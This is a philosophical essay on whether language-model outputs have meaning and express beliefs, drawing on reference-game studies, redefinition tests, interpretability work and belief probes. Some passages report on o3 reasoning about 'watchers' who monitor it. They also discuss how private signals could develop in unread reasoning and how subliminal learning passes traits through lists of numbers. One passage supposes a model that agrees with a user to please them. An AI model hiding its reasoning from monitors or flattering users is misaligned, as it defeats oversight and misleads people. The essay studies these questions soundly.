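VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *Flout at Your Own Risk*, studied cooperation between models that knew different things. In a text simulation, three models called Directors each had a different side view of a Lego structure, and a fourth, the Builder, had 20 turns to build it from their instructions. With GPT-4.1-mini in every role, the structure ended up only 5.8 percentage points closer to completion on average, even though the Builder had a tool for comparing moves. With GPT-5.4-mini as the Directors,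 the gain was 7.9 points. When all the models could see all three views but the Directors still had to give instructions, the gain was between 10 and 16 points. A single Builder that saw everything gained more than 60 points, but it also received three suitable moves to choose from at each turn, so this comparison overstates how much the need to communicate reduced progress.

The Builder's moves succeeded more often when the Directors described a block's colour, size and layer accurately. This finding depends on the words having their ordinary meanings. If "small blue block" meant only what a Director and a Builder had agreed on, a Director could have used it for a large green block and still been accurate. The study involved no people, so its results concern how well models converse with each other.

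### Agreeing on shorter names

Psychologists use a repeated reference game to study how people agree on names. Two partners see the same set of odd-looking figures. One describes a figure, the other tries to pick it out, and the same figures come up repeatedly. A person might begin with "the one that looks like an amber-orange colored dinosaur" and end with "the dinosaur". Such a temporary agreement between two particular people about how to refer to something is called a conceptual pact.

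A pact fixes what a phrase refers to within a conversation. The word "dinosaur" keeps its usual meaning, but these two people now use "the dinosaur" to refer to one particular figure. If users and models also form pacts, then a modest two-sided view, on which they settle meaning together, is right about phrases of this kind.

In *Talk Less, Interact Better*, Hua and Artzi (2024) tested five models on a version of the game with photographs. As a listener, GPT-4 followed people's increasingly short descriptions almost as well as a person would. As speakers, none of the models became more efficient unprompted, and GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer descriptions as the game went on. These three behaved like people only when the prompt told them to shorten their messages and reuse words from earlier ones.

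Experiments with newer models have included human partners. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), Jones, Lombardi and colleagues had pairs describe ten figures to each other over 50 rounds, swapping roles each round. Each figure came up once in every block of ten rounds, and both partners learned the correct figure after each round. The first experiment used GPT-5 and 109 people, who didn't know whether their partner was human.

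| Pair | Correct in first block | Correct by last block | Words per description by last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 |

Pairs of people started with about 20 words per description and cut this to six. Pairs of GPT-5 copies started with 58 and hardly shortened their descriptions, but they reused their words more than people did and became almost perfect at the game. Pairs made up of a person and GPT-5 improved a little but remained much worse at the game than the other two kinds of pair.

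One reason may be that people and GPT-5 described the figures differently. Comparisons such as "the ice skater" made up 68 per cent of descriptions in human pairs but only 5 per cent between copies of GPT-5, which mostly listed shapes instead. When people proposed a short name to GPT-5, it often didn't use it. In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use comparisons and to shorten its descriptions as the game went on. The mixed pairs' messages were then as short as those of human pairs, but the partners still chose the right figure less often and reused fewer words than human pairs did, so long messages can't have been the only problem. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners also need similar ways of seeing the figures.

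The first block is the most informative for a theory of meaning because each figure was appearing for the first time, so the partners couldn't have already agreed on a name for it. A matcher guessing at random would be right 10 per cent of the time, or about 29 per cent if they ruled out every figure that had already appeared in the block. The mixed pairs were right 54 per cent of the time. The obvious explanation is that both partners were using English words with their standing meanings, which were enough to pick out many of the figures before any pact existed.

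Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, got a more negative result with GPT-5.2. Their 89 pairs matched pictures of 12 baskets over four rounds and could discuss each basket freely. Human pairs improved their accuracy from 80 per cent to over 90. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy began at 85 per cent and fell by about 15 points a round. Accuracy also fell when two copies of GPT-5.2 were paired, from 92 per cent to 77.

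Part of this decline had little to do with meaning. In later rounds GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, so a person who understood the description would still put the basket in the wrong place. Zeng and colleagues had also turned off the model's reasoning to keep its replies fast. When they turned it on for a few games between copies of GPT-5.2, accuracy varied between 83 and 100 per cent but did not fall steadily. They ran each of these settings only once or twice, so the cause is still uncertain.

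### Sharing words without sharing a history

When two partners use the same words, they may have agreed on them, or they may only be describing the same thing in the same language. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, separated these explanations by combining rounds from two different pairs who had described the same figure at a similar stage of the game, as if the rounds came from one pair. The speakers in this "pseudo-pair" have both talked about the figure before, but never with each other. If overlap comes from a shared history, it should be lower in pseudo-pairs than in real pairs.

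About one in five turns in the 42 real human pairs contained wording that the partners shared. The odds of this were nearly seven times as high as in pseudo-pairs, whose members had not interacted with each other. For GPT-5, the share was much higher but almost the same in both conditions, at 97.9 per cent in 45 real pairs and 98.2 per cent in pseudo-pairs.

This is good evidence that overlap alone doesn't show agreement, but weaker evidence that copies of GPT-5 never form pacts. GPT-5's turns averaged 59 words to the humans' seven, so almost any two of its descriptions of a figure would share some words. The overlap measure started near 98 per cent and had little room to rise. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) illustrates the same difficulty with people and an AI solving puzzles together. The AI's messages contained most of the noun phrases that the people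 used, but the AI also used far more phrases than they did.

Jones and colleagues' results also suggest that the history helped GPT-5. Its copies improved from 56 per cent correct to 99, and a shared vocabulary alone can't explain the improvement, because they had that from the start. A likely explanation is that once both copies had learned which figure a long description referred to, repeating the description was enough to identify it. This would be a kind of pact, though an inefficient one.

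Training can make models more like people in this respect. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, had one model write four descriptions of a picture and a second model guess the picture from each. They then trained the first to prefer the shortest description that led to a correct guess. In games about photographs with human listeners, its messages became 41 per cent shorter as the game went on, while its success rate rose by 16 per cent. A model rewarded for success alone wrote messages that grew 7 per cent longer. Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, trained models on examples from television scripts, in which characters refer to things more briefly the second time. In a game played with words instead of pictures, these models shortened their messages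 by up to 26 per cent.

So models usually fail to shorten names because their training gives them little reason to be brief, not because they can't. This supports the view that models and users settle meanings together, but only for new names and phrases. In Vaduguru and colleagues' games, the model always described the pictures, and the person could influence a name only by guessing right or wrong. The person mostly learned the model's name for each picture, much as a model learns a code that a user announces.

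Partners in the mixed pairs often failed to converge, yet people could read GPT-5's descriptions and apply many of them correctly. This is a problem for the view that an ordinary reply has no meaning until user and model have converged.

### Choosing alike without talking

In Lewis's lantern game, two codes work equally well, but the players must both use the same one. People who can't talk to each other often manage to make the same choice by picking whatever stands out, which is called a focal point. For example, many people choose 1, 50 or 100 when asked to name the same number between 1 and 100 as a stranger.

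Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on questions that earlier researchers had put to about 50 people each in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They scored the answers by the probability that two players picked at random had given the same one. If mⱼ of n players choose option j, this is

CI = Σⱼ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / n(n − 1)

If eight of ten players choose heads and two choose tails, the score is (8 × 7 + 2 × 1) / (10 × 9), or about 0.64. An even split gives about 0.44.

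When told only to pick an answer, the models agreed with one another more than people did. When told to coordinate, they did about as well as the people in Amsterdam but clearly worse than those in Nottingham, where the focal answer more often depended on culture. More reasoning didn't help, and sometimes led a model to choose the first option on a shuffled list after a long argument. Asking the models for the option most culturally relevant to humans made them do as well as people or better.

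None of the options in these questions was a signal for anything, so the results concern a skill that would help in starting a new code, not the meaning of any reply. They also mostly compare agreement among models with agreement among people, but a user and a model could each be good at finding focal points and still find different ones.

### Giving an old word a new value

A user can avoid guesswork by stating what a word will mean. One test in *Inverse Scaling* (2023) gives the instruction "Redefine π as 462" and then asks for the first digit of π. The right answer is 4, and a model that uses the usual value answers 3. Larger models did worse than smaller ones. Every model family beat chance at its smallest size, but more than half were at or below chance at their largest, apparently because they had learned the usual meaning too well. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023)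 found the same trend with computer code. After a line that swapped the names of two Python functions, "len" and "print", models still preferred code that used the names in the usual way.

These models are several generations old, but newer ones have the same problem. Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Scale*, gave new values to well-known physical constants and units of measurement. They too found that performance fell and false confidence rose as models got larger. Changing the prompt style or answer format affected the results, but models still fell back on memorised values.

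Whether a reply about π is true depends on which value the symbol has in it.

| Reply | If "π" refers to 462 | If "π" refers to 3.14159… |
|---|---|---|
| "The first digit of π is 4." | true | false |
| "The first digit of π is 3." | false | true |

If the model follows the new definition and gives the first reply, everyone can agree that it has said something true about 462. The user's stipulation fixed what "π" refers to in this conversation, so the reply's content depends partly on the prompt. The ordinary meaning of "π" hasn't changed, and the next user who asks about circles will get the usual number.

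A lapse is harder to interpret. If the model replies with just "3", the question supplies the rest of the claim. The question was about the user's π, so the reply means that the first digit of 462 is 3, which is false. If the model instead replies, "The first digit of π is 3, because π is about 3.14," the sentence contains its own "π", so the model has arguably used the old name and said something true about the wrong number. Stone and Stojnić's account allows this reading. They would treat the user's "π" as a new name spelled like the old one, as with the aardvark called Napoleon, and the name in the reply would depend on which one the model selected. But if the user's definition governs the whole conversation, the longer reply is false too.

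On the two-sided view, the longer reply should have no settled meaning, because the user and the model are using "π" differently. But, as with the reply about the wrong Paris, the user can correct the mistake only by recognising what the reply already means. The lapse is evidence that conventional meaning strongly influences what models write, though it can't show that their words have conventional meaning.

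Redefinition tests are also harder to interpret when they concern the physical world. Suppose a prompt tells a model to take the speed of light as 100 metres per second. This might give the phrase "the speed of light" a new referent, or it might ask the model to imagine that light is slower, in which case every word keeps its usual meaning. Both readings can produce the same numerical answer, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model has accepted a new meaning.

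### What a new use does inside the model

Answers alone don't reveal whether a model has changed how it represents a word. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B. They placed unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a grid, and gave the model a long list of words produced by wandering from each word to one of its neighbours. The model never received the grid itself. To see whether it had picked up the arrangement, they measured

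E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the model's average vector for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. E is low when neighbours have similar vectors. As the list grew, E fell, and a plot of the vectors came to look like the grid. Shortly afterwards, the model became much better at predicting a permissible next word.

The old associations sometimes persisted. When Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week in a scrambled ring, the two directions in which the vectors varied most still showed the days in their usual order, and the scrambled ring appeared in the next two. But with enough context, the model's predictions followed the scrambled order.

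Park and colleagues connect their findings with conceptual role semantics, on which a new role would be a new meaning. But the list gives "apple" only a new set of neighbours. A person could learn that "apple" comes after "bird" in a memory game without meaning anything new by "apple". The experiment shows that a prompt can reshape the states behind a reply, which matters if a reply's content in context comes from those states. It does not change the standing meaning of "apple", and the results for the days of the week suggest that a model can represent a word's usual and temporary associations together.

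A reshaped state also needs to affect what the model writes next. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with four other open models and again found the grid in their vectors. The models reliably predicted a permissible next word when they continued the list directly. They did much worse when the list was in the user's message and they had to continue it in their reply, although their vectors reflected the grid just as well.

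Lepori and colleagues then gave the models examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two places below it on the grid, and asked them to apply it to a new word. Even on the easiest grids, the models got only about 40 per cent right. When the prompt stated each word's position, some scored above 75 per cent, so they could learn the rule but made poor use of the arrangement they had learned from the list. The strongest commercial reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, sometimes succeeded without being told the positions, but not reliably.

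## Outputs with no prompt, no reader or no ordinary words

In the reference games, the models had a prompt, a partner and ordinary English, so the games can't show which of these meaning depends on. Other cases lack at least one of these. An ant and a wave have no language, some models write text that no user asked for or that nobody reads, and in one experiment a model passed on a preference for owls through lists of numbers.

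### An ant and a wave

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and isn't trying to draw anyone, so Putnam concluded that the trail doesn't depict him. He thought that a trail spelling out Churchill's name wouldn't refer to him either. Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that a photograph of such a trail would have no more meaning than the trail.

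*Against Theory, now with bots!* recounts a similar example that the literary critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels gave in 1982. Someone walking on a beach finds the first stanza of Wordsworth's "A Slumber Did My Spirit Seal" in the sand. A wave then washes up and leaves the second stanza. The walker can attribute the poem to an agent, such as a living sea or Wordsworth's ghost, or to "nonintentional effects of mechanical processes" such as erosion. Knapp and Michaels held that in the second case the marks only resemble words. Because they thought there is no language without intention, they concluded that whether computers can speak depends on whether they can have intentions. Denson's *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* describes how critics now compare language models with the wave. In these critics' view, a model's output is itself a kind of prompt, and the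 reader responds by supplying the meaning.

Hobbs (1988), in *Against Confusion*, has the opposite intuition about the wave. He thinks the marks are words, because otherwise the event wouldn't be remarkable. This is a weak reason, since a cloud shaped exactly like a dog would be remarkable without being a dog. But Hobbs gives little weight to anyone's intuitions about such an unlikely event, and turns to more ordinary examples. The *New York Times* once reported that the Pioneer 10 spacecraft carried a message in the form of a "plague", when it meant "plaque". The sentence is funny because of a meaning nobody intended. Hobbs's other example is a pocket calculator that displays 169.88 when someone types in 1129.35 − 959.47. The designers never considered this calculation, and the calculator intends nothing, but a taxpayer could copy the answer onto a tax return and be legally responsible for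 it.

An intentionalist can answer both examples by appealing to general intentions, such as the printer's intention to print English and the designers' intention that every display stand for a number. But the calculator reveals a gap in Knapp and Michaels's argument. Their walker has to choose between an agent and an accident. A calculator's answer is mechanical, so it isn't the act of an agent, but it depends reliably on the sum, so it isn't an accident either.

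A model's output is also mechanical without being an accident, because its words depend on how people have used them. If English speakers had always called the capital of Spain "Marlow", the training text would have been different, and a model would answer "Marlow". The ant, by contrast, would have crawled along the same path whatever English speakers called a bat.

This difference supports some accounts of meaning more than others. Anyone who thinks that words get their meaning from their causal history can say that the model's words have the right history and the ant's marks don't. Stone and Stojnić can add that a model, unlike a wave, selects its words from something like a lexicon. The difference isn't enough for an intentionalist, because text can depend on English usage without anyone intending anything by it. It is irrelevant if readers supply all the meaning, since Sita can interpret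 a trail as easily as a reply.

The literary theorist Stanley Fish gives an example that seems to favour the intentionalist, in which a rock appears to have the word "help" carved into it. Fish thinks that once we learn that erosion made the marks, we stop trying to interpret them. But people who learn that a chatbot wrote "Madrid is the capital of Spain" usually go on treating it as an answer. One explanation is that the chatbot's output, unlike the marks on the rock, consists of real words. Another is that the output is merely a good guide to the facts, as tree rings are to past rainfall, and tree rings aren't language. So the fact that people still treat the reply as an answer doesn't prove that it has a meaning.

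The philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi suggests a further difference between a model and a wave. To write, a model has to combine many pieces into a connected whole. Fazi concludes that its output is real language, even though the model has no intentions and its words don't refer to anything outside it. On this view, the model represents "a world" of its own, not the world. Denson agrees that this combining is important but rejects the separate world. That rejection seems right for ordinary replies. If "Madrid" in a reply belonged only to a world inside the model, the reply wouldn't answer a question about Spain.

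### Text that no user asked for

For *Magpie* (2024), Xu, Jiang and colleagues gave chat versions of Meta's Llama 3 only the header that chat software puts before a user's message. The models continued the text by writing the sort of message a user might send. The researchers then gave each message back to the model, which replied to it. They collected four million instructions with replies this way and selected 300,000 to train other models.

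The prompt that produced these instructions contained no topic, no request and no words from a user. Suppose one of the instructions was "What is the capital of Spain?" and the reply was "Madrid". Nobody wanted to know the answer, but the question still determines which claim "Madrid" makes, just as it would if a person had asked it. This suggests that the words of a prompt determine which claim a reply makes, rather than the intentions of the person who typed them.

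Hattiangadi and Schoubye would deny that either text means anything. They allow that a reply might get some meaning from a user's prompt, but here there is no user. Models trained on the instructions learned to answer people's questions, but that doesn't show the instructions were meaningful. Training adjusts weights to make certain strings more probable, and would work just as well if the strings were meaningless.

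Without a user, some words lose their reference. Suppose the model, writing in the user's place, produces "My cat Biscuit won't eat." In an actual user's message, "Biscuit" would refer to a particular cat and "my" to its owner, but here there is no cat or owner to refer to. The words "cat" and "eat" still mean what they usually do. A user therefore seems necessary for some references to particular people and things, but not for the standing meanings of words.

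*AI-generated podcasts* (2025) describes a similar case. NotebookLM, a Google tool that turns documents into conversations between two synthetic podcast hosts, produced several episodes from an empty PDF. The model still had instructions, apparently including one to quote from the document, and in one episode it gave "xx" as the quotation. The paper points out that this also changed the meaning of the preceding words, because a listener who had taken them to introduce a quotation learns that there was nothing to quote.

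Hobbs finds the same effect in Japanese linked poetry. Several poets take turns adding stanzas until there are 36, and each stanza has to connect with the one before it. A new stanza often forces readers to reinterpret the previous one, changing its setting, the sex of the person in it or even the meanings of its words. The previous stanza then has two meanings, only one of which its author intended. This is good evidence that later text can affect the meaning of earlier text, but weaker evidence that meaning does not require intentions, because the next poet may have intended the second meaning. In the podcast, neither the introduction nor "xx" had an author who could have intended such a meaning.

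The two-sided view is hard to apply to the question about Spain, because no user had adjusted to Llama 3 when the model wrote the question. A defender could say that the question acquires a meaning later, when somebody reads it. But some text is never read, and on this account it would never acquire a meaning.

### Two models and no reader

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), a report released with it, describes conversations between two copies of the model. Their instructions were very open; some told them they were free to do whatever they liked. In 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the copies nearly always moved from greetings to philosophical discussion of consciousness, and then to gratitude and spiritual themes. By the end, many pairs were exchanging Sanskrit, emoji or blank space.

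If a reply means only what its user takes it to mean, then these conversations meant nothing until somebody at Anthropic read the transcripts. A practical example makes this harder to believe. Suppose one program sends another a message that a file is corrupt, and the second program deletes the file, which was in fact fine. An engineer who reads the log the next morning wants to know what the message meant when the second program acted on it. On the one-sided view, it meant nothing then. Those who explain chatbots as props can avoid this conclusion, but only if they let the rules of English determine the message's content, regardless of how the engineer reads it.

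The two-sided view could allow both parties to be models, as the copies of GPT-5 may have been when they became almost perfect at the repeated reference game. Accepting this means giving up the claim that meaning arises only between a user and a model. The copies also began the game with a shared vocabulary that came from human writers.

The emoji are a better test of whether models can create meaning by themselves, because a row of spirals has little established meaning. The transcripts alone can't show whether the spirals became a signal between the two copies or each copy was just continuing a pattern. To find out, researchers could replace the spirals with another symbol and see whether the next turns changed in any way beyond copying it. If they didn't, the spirals would carry no message, like the lantern that the sexton hangs every night.

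### Strange words in unread reasoning

Stone and Stojnić mention that when a model reasons in writing before it replies, software often summarises the reasoning for the user, who may never see the original. The original reasoning still has a use, since the model's later steps depend on the earlier ones.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a 2025 paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes the reasoning of OpenAI's model o3. Much of the reasoning was readable English, but some passages used words such as "disclaim", "vantage", "overshadow" and "illusions" in ways that English speakers don't. The model also wrote about "watchers", apparently meaning people who might be monitoring it.

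"Watchers" is the easiest of these to explain, because people who monitor a model are watching it. The word has its ordinary meaning, and the surrounding text makes clear who the watchers are. "Illusions" is harder. There are at least three possibilities:

- The word has its ordinary meaning, and the sentence it appears in is false or absurd.
- The word has acquired a new use in the model's reasoning, as a private abbreviation does in someone's notes.
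- The word does nothing, and the model would reach the same conclusion without it.

The Lewis game suggests how the second could happen. Lewis's sexton and Revere are two people, but one model could play both roles, the sexton at an early step in its reasoning and Revere at a later one. If training rewards only the final answer, it will favour any word at the early step that helps at the later one, whether or not English speakers use the word that way. A new signal could then develop without a user taking part or anyone reading it.

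Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by replacing "illusions" with an ordinary word, or deleting it, and letting the model continue from there. If neither edit changed the conclusion, the word was probably filler. If the model continued in the same way only when the replacement was, say, "deception", that would be some evidence that it had been using "illusions" to mean deception. Strange words on their own are evidence only that training had stopped favouring ordinary English in this text.

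Those who think that words keep their conventional meaning can accept a new use as long as they treat it as a new word with the same spelling. Stone and Stojnić already say this about the aardvark called Napoleon. They also allow that when a model malfunctions, its output may be a different word from the one it appears to be, or not a word at all. Their examples are glitch tokens, rare strings that can reliably cause strange behaviour when they occur in a prompt. The exception is reasonable, but it means that whether "illusions" in o3's reasoning is the English word depends on how the model came to produce it, which a reader can't tell from the text.

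### Owls in a list of numbers

Cloud and colleagues discovered what they call subliminal learning in 2025. Their experiment had four steps:

1. They instructed a model, the teacher, to love a certain animal, such as owls.
2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of numbers, and removed anything that wasn't a plain list.
3. They trained a second model, the student, on about 10,000 of these lists.
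4. They asked the student about its favourite animal.

With GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, the student named owls more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent before training. Lists from a teacher that had no instruction about owls didn't have this effect. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives an example with cats, in which the student wrote "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Researchers have also found the effect in models made by Alibaba and Google. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a training method that saves computation by adjusting only a small set of added weights, so the effect may not occur with every kind of training.

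The numbers don't seem to have contained a secret message about owls. The liking generally didn't pass to a student that had started from different weights, and it didn't pass when the researchers put the lists in a model's prompt instead of training on them. A model that could decode such a message should have been able to do so from a prompt.

Cloud and colleagues proved a result that helps to explain this. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical weights, and that some training has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount, t. Let J be a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly, so that Jt is roughly how far the teacher's outputs have moved. If the student then takes one small training step towards the teacher's outputs, its weights change by

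s = α JᵀJt

where α is the size of the step and Jᵀ turns differences in outputs back into changes in weights. Multiplying the two changes together gives

s · t = α ‖Jt‖² ≥ 0

A positive product means that the student's weights have moved in broadly the same direction as the teacher's. The right-hand side is a square, so it can never be negative, whatever the outputs are about. Imitating the teacher's numbers can therefore bring the student closer to the teacher in other ways, including its liking for owls. If the two models start from different weights, they don't share the same J, and the argument fails. (It also assumes that training gave the teacher its liking. In the owl experiment an instruction did, so the proof covers that case only if the instruction acted much like a small change in the weights.)

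The lists carried information about the teacher, in the sense that they would have been slightly different if the teacher had not been told to love owls. Tree rings carry information about rainfall in the same sense, but this isn't enough for linguistic meaning. Someone can draw a false conclusion from a tree ring, but the ring itself can't be false. Similarly, none of the teacher's lists could be a false statement about owls. The numeral "782" in a list stands for 782, as it does anywhere else, and no convention connects it with birds.

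A theory on which meaning depends on function gives the same result. The lists passed on the liking for owls as a side effect, and nothing in the experiment favoured certain lists for doing so. If engineers instead rewarded the teacher whenever its lists produced a student that loved owls, the patterns in the lists would have the function of producing such students, and it would be more reasonable to call them signals. They would still be more like an instruction to the student's weights than a sentence, since the student couldn't use them to work out anything about owls.

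### How each account judges the cases

The table gives each account's verdict on whether the text has meaning.

| Where meaning comes from | Ant's trail or wave's poem | Question written with no user | Two models talking | "Illusions" in unread reasoning | Numbers from the owl-loving teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventions of the language | No, these aren't words | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it is a new word or no word | They stand for numbers |
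| Training text | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, its ordinary meaning | They stand for numbers |
| Intentions, which models lack | No | No | No | No | No |
| The model's own states | No | Yes, if the states have content | Yes, if the states have content | Whatever the states give it | Numbers, and perhaps owls |
| The user's interpretation | Yes, once someone reads it | Only once someone reads it | Only once someone reads it | Only once someone reads it | Only once someone reads them |
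| User and model adjusting to each other | No | No | No, unless two models can be the parties | No, unless the model can be both parties | No |

The one-sided view has the implications that are hardest to accept. It treats the ant's trail and a model's answer alike, and it implies that the message about the corrupt file is meaningless even as another program acts on it. Similarly, the strict two-sided view implies that Llama 3's question, "What is the capital of Spain?", is meaningless in the file of instructions, though a user who typed the same words into a chat would get an answer.

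The owl example also suggests that an output needn't be about every contentful state that influences it. If the teacher model had a state about owls, that state influenced the numbers, but the numbers aren't about owls.

The intentionalist is consistent, answering "no" in every column. The drawback is that a model's message to another model can't be false, any more than the ant's trail can. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept this, and would say that the engineer reading the log is only pretending that somebody wrote it.

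The first two accounts also imply, awkwardly, that the poem the wave leaves in the sand is only a set of marks. The critic Toril Moi objects that anyone who saw it would recognise the words immediately, and couldn't go back to seeing mere marks after learning how they got there. She is right about the experience of reading them, but that doesn't show that they are words. A hollow that rain has worn into the exact shape of a footprint still looks like a footprint to someone who knows that nobody has walked there.

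## When a reply is evidence of a belief

Even if "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is a true English sentence when Claude produces it, that doesn't show that Claude believes it. An actor's lines have meaning whether or not the actor believes them. A system could also have beliefs that its sentences don't express, just as someone who translates a horoscope may have many beliefs about the planets that don't appear in the translation.

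The value of a reply as evidence of a belief depends heavily on the prompt. If a user asks for the capital of Spain and the model replies "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the obvious explanation is that the model has information about Spain and used it. If the user asks for a translation of "Madrid es la capital de España", the same six words are much weaker evidence, because a good translator would just as readily translate the false sentence "Barcelona es la capital de España". So the prompt matters here even if it doesn't help determine what the words mean.

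### Which accounts of meaning involve belief

Most accounts of where a reply's meaning comes from don't cover belief. If English conventions or the history of the words are enough to make a reply meaningful, it can be meaningful whether or not the model believes anything. The comparison with photocopiers even rests on the assumption that models have no beliefs. If the user supplies the meaning, only the user's attitudes matter. A user playing Mallory's game of make-believe may imagine a character who believes that Madrid is the capital, but that doesn't make the character a real believer.

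Hattiangadi and Schoubye require a speaker to have only implicit beliefs about the words and how others will interpret them. She doesn't have to believe what she says, since a liar's words have literal meaning too. So if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right about meaning but wrong about models, a meaningful reply about Madrid would show that the model has beliefs about English, but not that it has any about Spain.

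Even if the model's own states supply a reply's meaning, they may not be beliefs. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes a proposition, such as that it is hot outside, from the attitudes a system can have to it, such as belief or desire. A state with the content that Madrid is the capital of Spain could be a belief, a supposition, or a record of what the user thinks.

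The view that user and model create meaning together may or may not require the model to have beliefs, depending on the version. Davidson's version requires a speaker to have intentions, and so presumably beliefs. The simplest players of the lantern game have neither and still arrive at a code.

### Judging belief by behaviour

To decide whether a reply expresses a belief, we need a standard for belief. According to interpretationism, to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways best explained by attributing them. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's version, on which a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough, whatever the system is like inside.

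The philosopher Daniel Dennett explained how to predict a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to pursue those goals.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that we can often work out a system's beliefs, desires or actions if we know the other two. When a hungry dog runs to the kitchen, we can infer that it probably believes there is food there, because we can safely assume that it wants food. It is much less clear what a model wants, if it wants anything. Suppose a user writes "Sydney is the capital of Australia, isn't it?" and the model replies "Yes". The model may believe that Sydney is the capital, or it may believe that Canberra is and want to please the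 user. A chat usually contains no other action to compare with the reply, but a model that also edits files or runs programs gives us more evidence.

Cappelen and Dever defend the "whole hog" view, on which models like ChatGPT have beliefs, desires and intentions in the full sense. They think ordinary descriptions of what models do are enough to establish this. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe this as a direct argument that models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. The steps in between are ones we already use with people. Someone who answers a question about Spain normally knows the answer, and someone who knows that Madrid is the capital also believes it. The argument doesn't depend on a theory of belief or on how models work.

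The weak point is the word "answer". A recorded timetable answers questions about trains in the sense that it provides the right information, but it doesn't know anything. If answering requires knowledge, we have to show that a model does more than the timetable before we can say that it answers. Cappelen and Dever could appeal to their claim that the impression of talking to an agent soon disappears with ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot, but lasts with a modern model. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* replies that accuracy can decline in long conversations, and that a lasting impression may still be wrong, since better performance could just strengthen the illusion. That is a fair reply about impressions, but interpretationists care about how well an attribution predicts behaviour, and on that measure the difference between ELIZA and a modern model matters.

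DeVita (2026) objects in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that interpretationism attributes too much. We can explain a robot vacuum cleaner's movements by saying that it wants to clean the flat, and the chess computer Deep Blue's moves by saying that it knows how to play chess. DeVita thinks such explanations can account for the behaviour and still be inaccurate, because words like "want" and "know" imply the psychology of living things. DeVita would rather describe a model as a system that takes a query, draws on stored information and produces an output, in some cases with a degree of certainty between 0 and 1.

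The vacuum cleaner is less of a problem if we attribute beliefs only when doing so best explains behaviour. A short description of the cleaner's program predicts everything that "it wants to clean the flat" predicts, and more. Nobody can predict a language model's replies from a short description of its program, so an interpretationist can treat the two cases differently. Under DeVita's alternative, we would still have to infer from a model's replies and choices how certain it was.

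### Belief as an internal state

Representational views require more than behaviour. The system must contain a state that represents what it believes and functions as a belief. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a common test for this, which is to list the functions of belief in common-sense psychology and check whether a candidate state has them.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain why they would look inside a model. To find out whether a person thinks that rain is more likely than snow, we can offer a dollar if it rains or a dollar if it snows and see which they choose. A model can't collect the dollar, and might not care about it if it could. On the other hand, researchers can inspect and change every number inside a model, which nobody can do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four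 conditions for a belief-like state, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: on questions that the model should be able to answer, the state mostly marks true sentences as true and false ones as false. Otherwise it couldn't help explain the model's success.
- Coherence: the state treats "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" alike. It also covers sentences that combine others with words like "and" and "not".
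- Uniformity: the same state marks truth in every subject, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the state when it works out what to output.

Meeting one condition isn't enough. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that used only a model's activations to tell true sentences from false ones with high accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that the sentences contained no negations, and when they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had tracked something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but wasn't truth. Coherence alone isn't enough either, because a state that tracked what most Westerners believe could also be coherent.

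The use condition requires an experiment like the one that replaced Texas with California in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To test for a belief about Madrid, researchers could change the state that marks "Madrid is the capital of Spain" as true, then ask the model to plan a visit to the Spanish parliament. If the plan changed, the model was relying on the state. If editing the state affected only whether the model wrote "true" after the sentence, the state would be a poor candidate for a belief.

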